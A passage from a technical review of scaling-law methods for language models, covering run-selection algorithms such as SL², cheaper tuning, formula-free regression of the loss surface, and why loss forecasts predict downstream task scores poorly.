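Skaling fitted to the L alone predicted better than the additive formula fitted to the full grid in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was the runs inside the Farseer range, where Skaling's error was 0.85% and the additive formula's was 0.77%.

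The additive formula does badly on an L-shaped grid because it adds the gains measured along the two edges and leaves out the interaction, which matters most in the far corner. An L-shaped grid therefore saves compute only if the formula includes the interaction and the interaction is as strong in the far corner as near the edges. As in the full-grid tests, only a few runs lay in that corner.

### Letting an algorithm choose the runs

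*Spend Less, Fit Better* introduces SL², a method that chooses runs one at a time. Researchers first list the runs they could afford and the large runs they want to predict. SL² starts with some of the cheapest runs and finds several sets of constants that fit them. For each remaining candidate, it estimates how much the result would reduce uncertainty about the large runs and weighs this against the run's cost. It selects the best candidate, adds the measured loss to the data and refits the formula.

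Li and colleagues tested SL² on eight kinds of scaling problem by replaying experiments that other teams had completed. One test used the 404 runs of the Farseer grid to predict seven larger runs with the nine-constant Farseer formula.

| Runs used | R² on the seven large runs |
|---|---|
| SL², 1% of the compute | 0.60 |
| SL², 5% | 0.88 |
| SL², 10% | 0.93 |
| Random choice, 10% | 0.79 |
| Cheapest runs first, 10% | 0.68 |
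| All 404 runs | 0.91 |

A tenth of the compute did about as well as all of it. R² is a rough measure with only seven test runs, so the small lead over the full grid means little. But across the eight problems, SL² with its largest budget usually matched or beat a fit to all the runs. This can happen because a slightly wrong formula cannot fit both small and large runs exactly, and many small runs pull the fit away from the large ones. Using only high-compute runs does not solve the problem, since the higher-compute half of the Farseer grid gave an R² of only 0.79. The team warns that the method may fail if the loss changes abruptly beyond the runs that the budget allows.

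*Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (Jha, Onuţu and colleagues, 2026) also reduces the amount of tuning needed. Searching for good training settings at every grid point produces many runs that turn out to be useless, because the formula needs only the best loss at each scale. The paper's method starts with small budgets and gradually moves to larger ones, training a few configurations and estimating the losses of the rest with a statistical model. The researchers then fit the formula to both the measured and estimated losses.

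In a replay of the OpenEuroLLM experiments, the method recovered nearly the same curve of loss against compute with 10 to 100 times less compute. With 1% of the full budget, its predictions at 10^29 operations differed from those of the full fit by 1.6% on average, and with 10% of the budget by 0.06%. These figures measure only agreement with the full fit, because nobody has trained a model at that scale. If the full fit extrapolates badly, the fit made with less compute will too. The result also covers only the curve of loss against compute, not the whole surface over N and D.

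### Regression without a formula

Barkeshli and colleagues suggest replacing the additive formula with a general-purpose method that learns the surface. They tried two methods on the recovered 2022 runs, again without the five outliers: a small neural network that predicts the loss from N and D, and kernel regression, which predicts the loss at a point mainly from the measured losses nearby. They fitted each method to 80% of the runs and tested it on the other 20%, repeating this for 20 random splits.

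The additive formula's average squared error on the test runs was almost twice that of either alternative. On one of their own sets of runs, it was 30 to 40 times as large. The network had about 265,000 adjustable weights and only 192 runs to learn from, but it predicted the held-out runs better than a formula with five constants.

The interaction between model size and data may be part of the reason. The additive formula fitted the 2022 runs with a mean squared error of 0.00048. When the team instead fitted a separate learning curve to each model size, the mean squared error fell to 0.00008, and most data exponents lay between 0.3 and 0.6. Separate curves have many more constants, so some of that improvement was inevitable.

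A learned surface has no fitted floor or exponents to compare with other studies. It also has no simple formula for the best N and D, so the team evaluated the network on a fine grid and found the lowest loss at each compute budget C. The best model size grew as C^0.48, close to the exponent of 0.51 from the additive fit.

Extrapolation is the larger problem. The test held out a random 20% of the runs, which mostly lie among the other 80%, so it measured interpolation. Even near the edges of the grid, Barkeshli and colleagues found the learned surface less accurate, and they usually had to cut off the lowest and highest budgets by hand. Far outside the grid, their kernel method's predictions return to the average loss of the training runs, so it would predict that an enormous model does worse than a medium-sized one. A formula can also be wrong there, but its shape reflects how losses have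 behaved elsewhere. Regression therefore works well for filling gaps inside a grid but poorly for planning a run outside it.

### What a loss forecast covers

A fitted surface predicts the loss of a model built and trained in the same way as the fitted runs and tested on the same text. To be useful, a forecast should also be reported with how far it extends beyond those runs and how much the plausible fits differ there. Marin Community's *About Delphi* (2026) accompanies an openly released family of language models trained with a common recipe. Its developers extended the models' scaling laws to 300 times the fitted range. The recipe aims to make the best use of training compute and uses mostly English web text. For smaller models trained for longer, the developers measured the loss penalty separately.

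The forecast loss is also an average over many kinds of text. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) warn in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* that the smooth trend of an average can hide differences between kinds of text. They trained 255 transformers and tracked the gaps in loss between test texts as compute grew.

Scores on particular tasks are even harder to predict. The average loss can fall for a long time without wrong answers becoming right, as also happens with image classifiers. It can also fall because the model gets better at predicting text unrelated to the task.

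Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related scores to loss. In the favourable case, a task's score follows a smooth curve such as

score = a·exp(c·x) + b

where x is the loss on a validation text. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, improved in this predictable way. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to tell.

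The relation also varied with details of the test. On CoQA, a set of questions asked in conversation, which training text seemed better at a given loss depended on whether the researchers measured the loss on web pages or computer code. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used a different number of answer choices, among other changes.

The relation is more dependable when the training text stays the same. In their 2026 review, Lourie and colleagues describe evidence that models trained on the same data with equal loss have similar abilities, even if their size, design, training settings or tokenizer differ. A developer can then forecast in two stages, from N and D to loss and from loss to a task score. Fitting the second curve requires separate measurements over a wide enough range of losses. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions,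 one group of models showed no trend because their losses were too similar, while a group with a wider range did show one.
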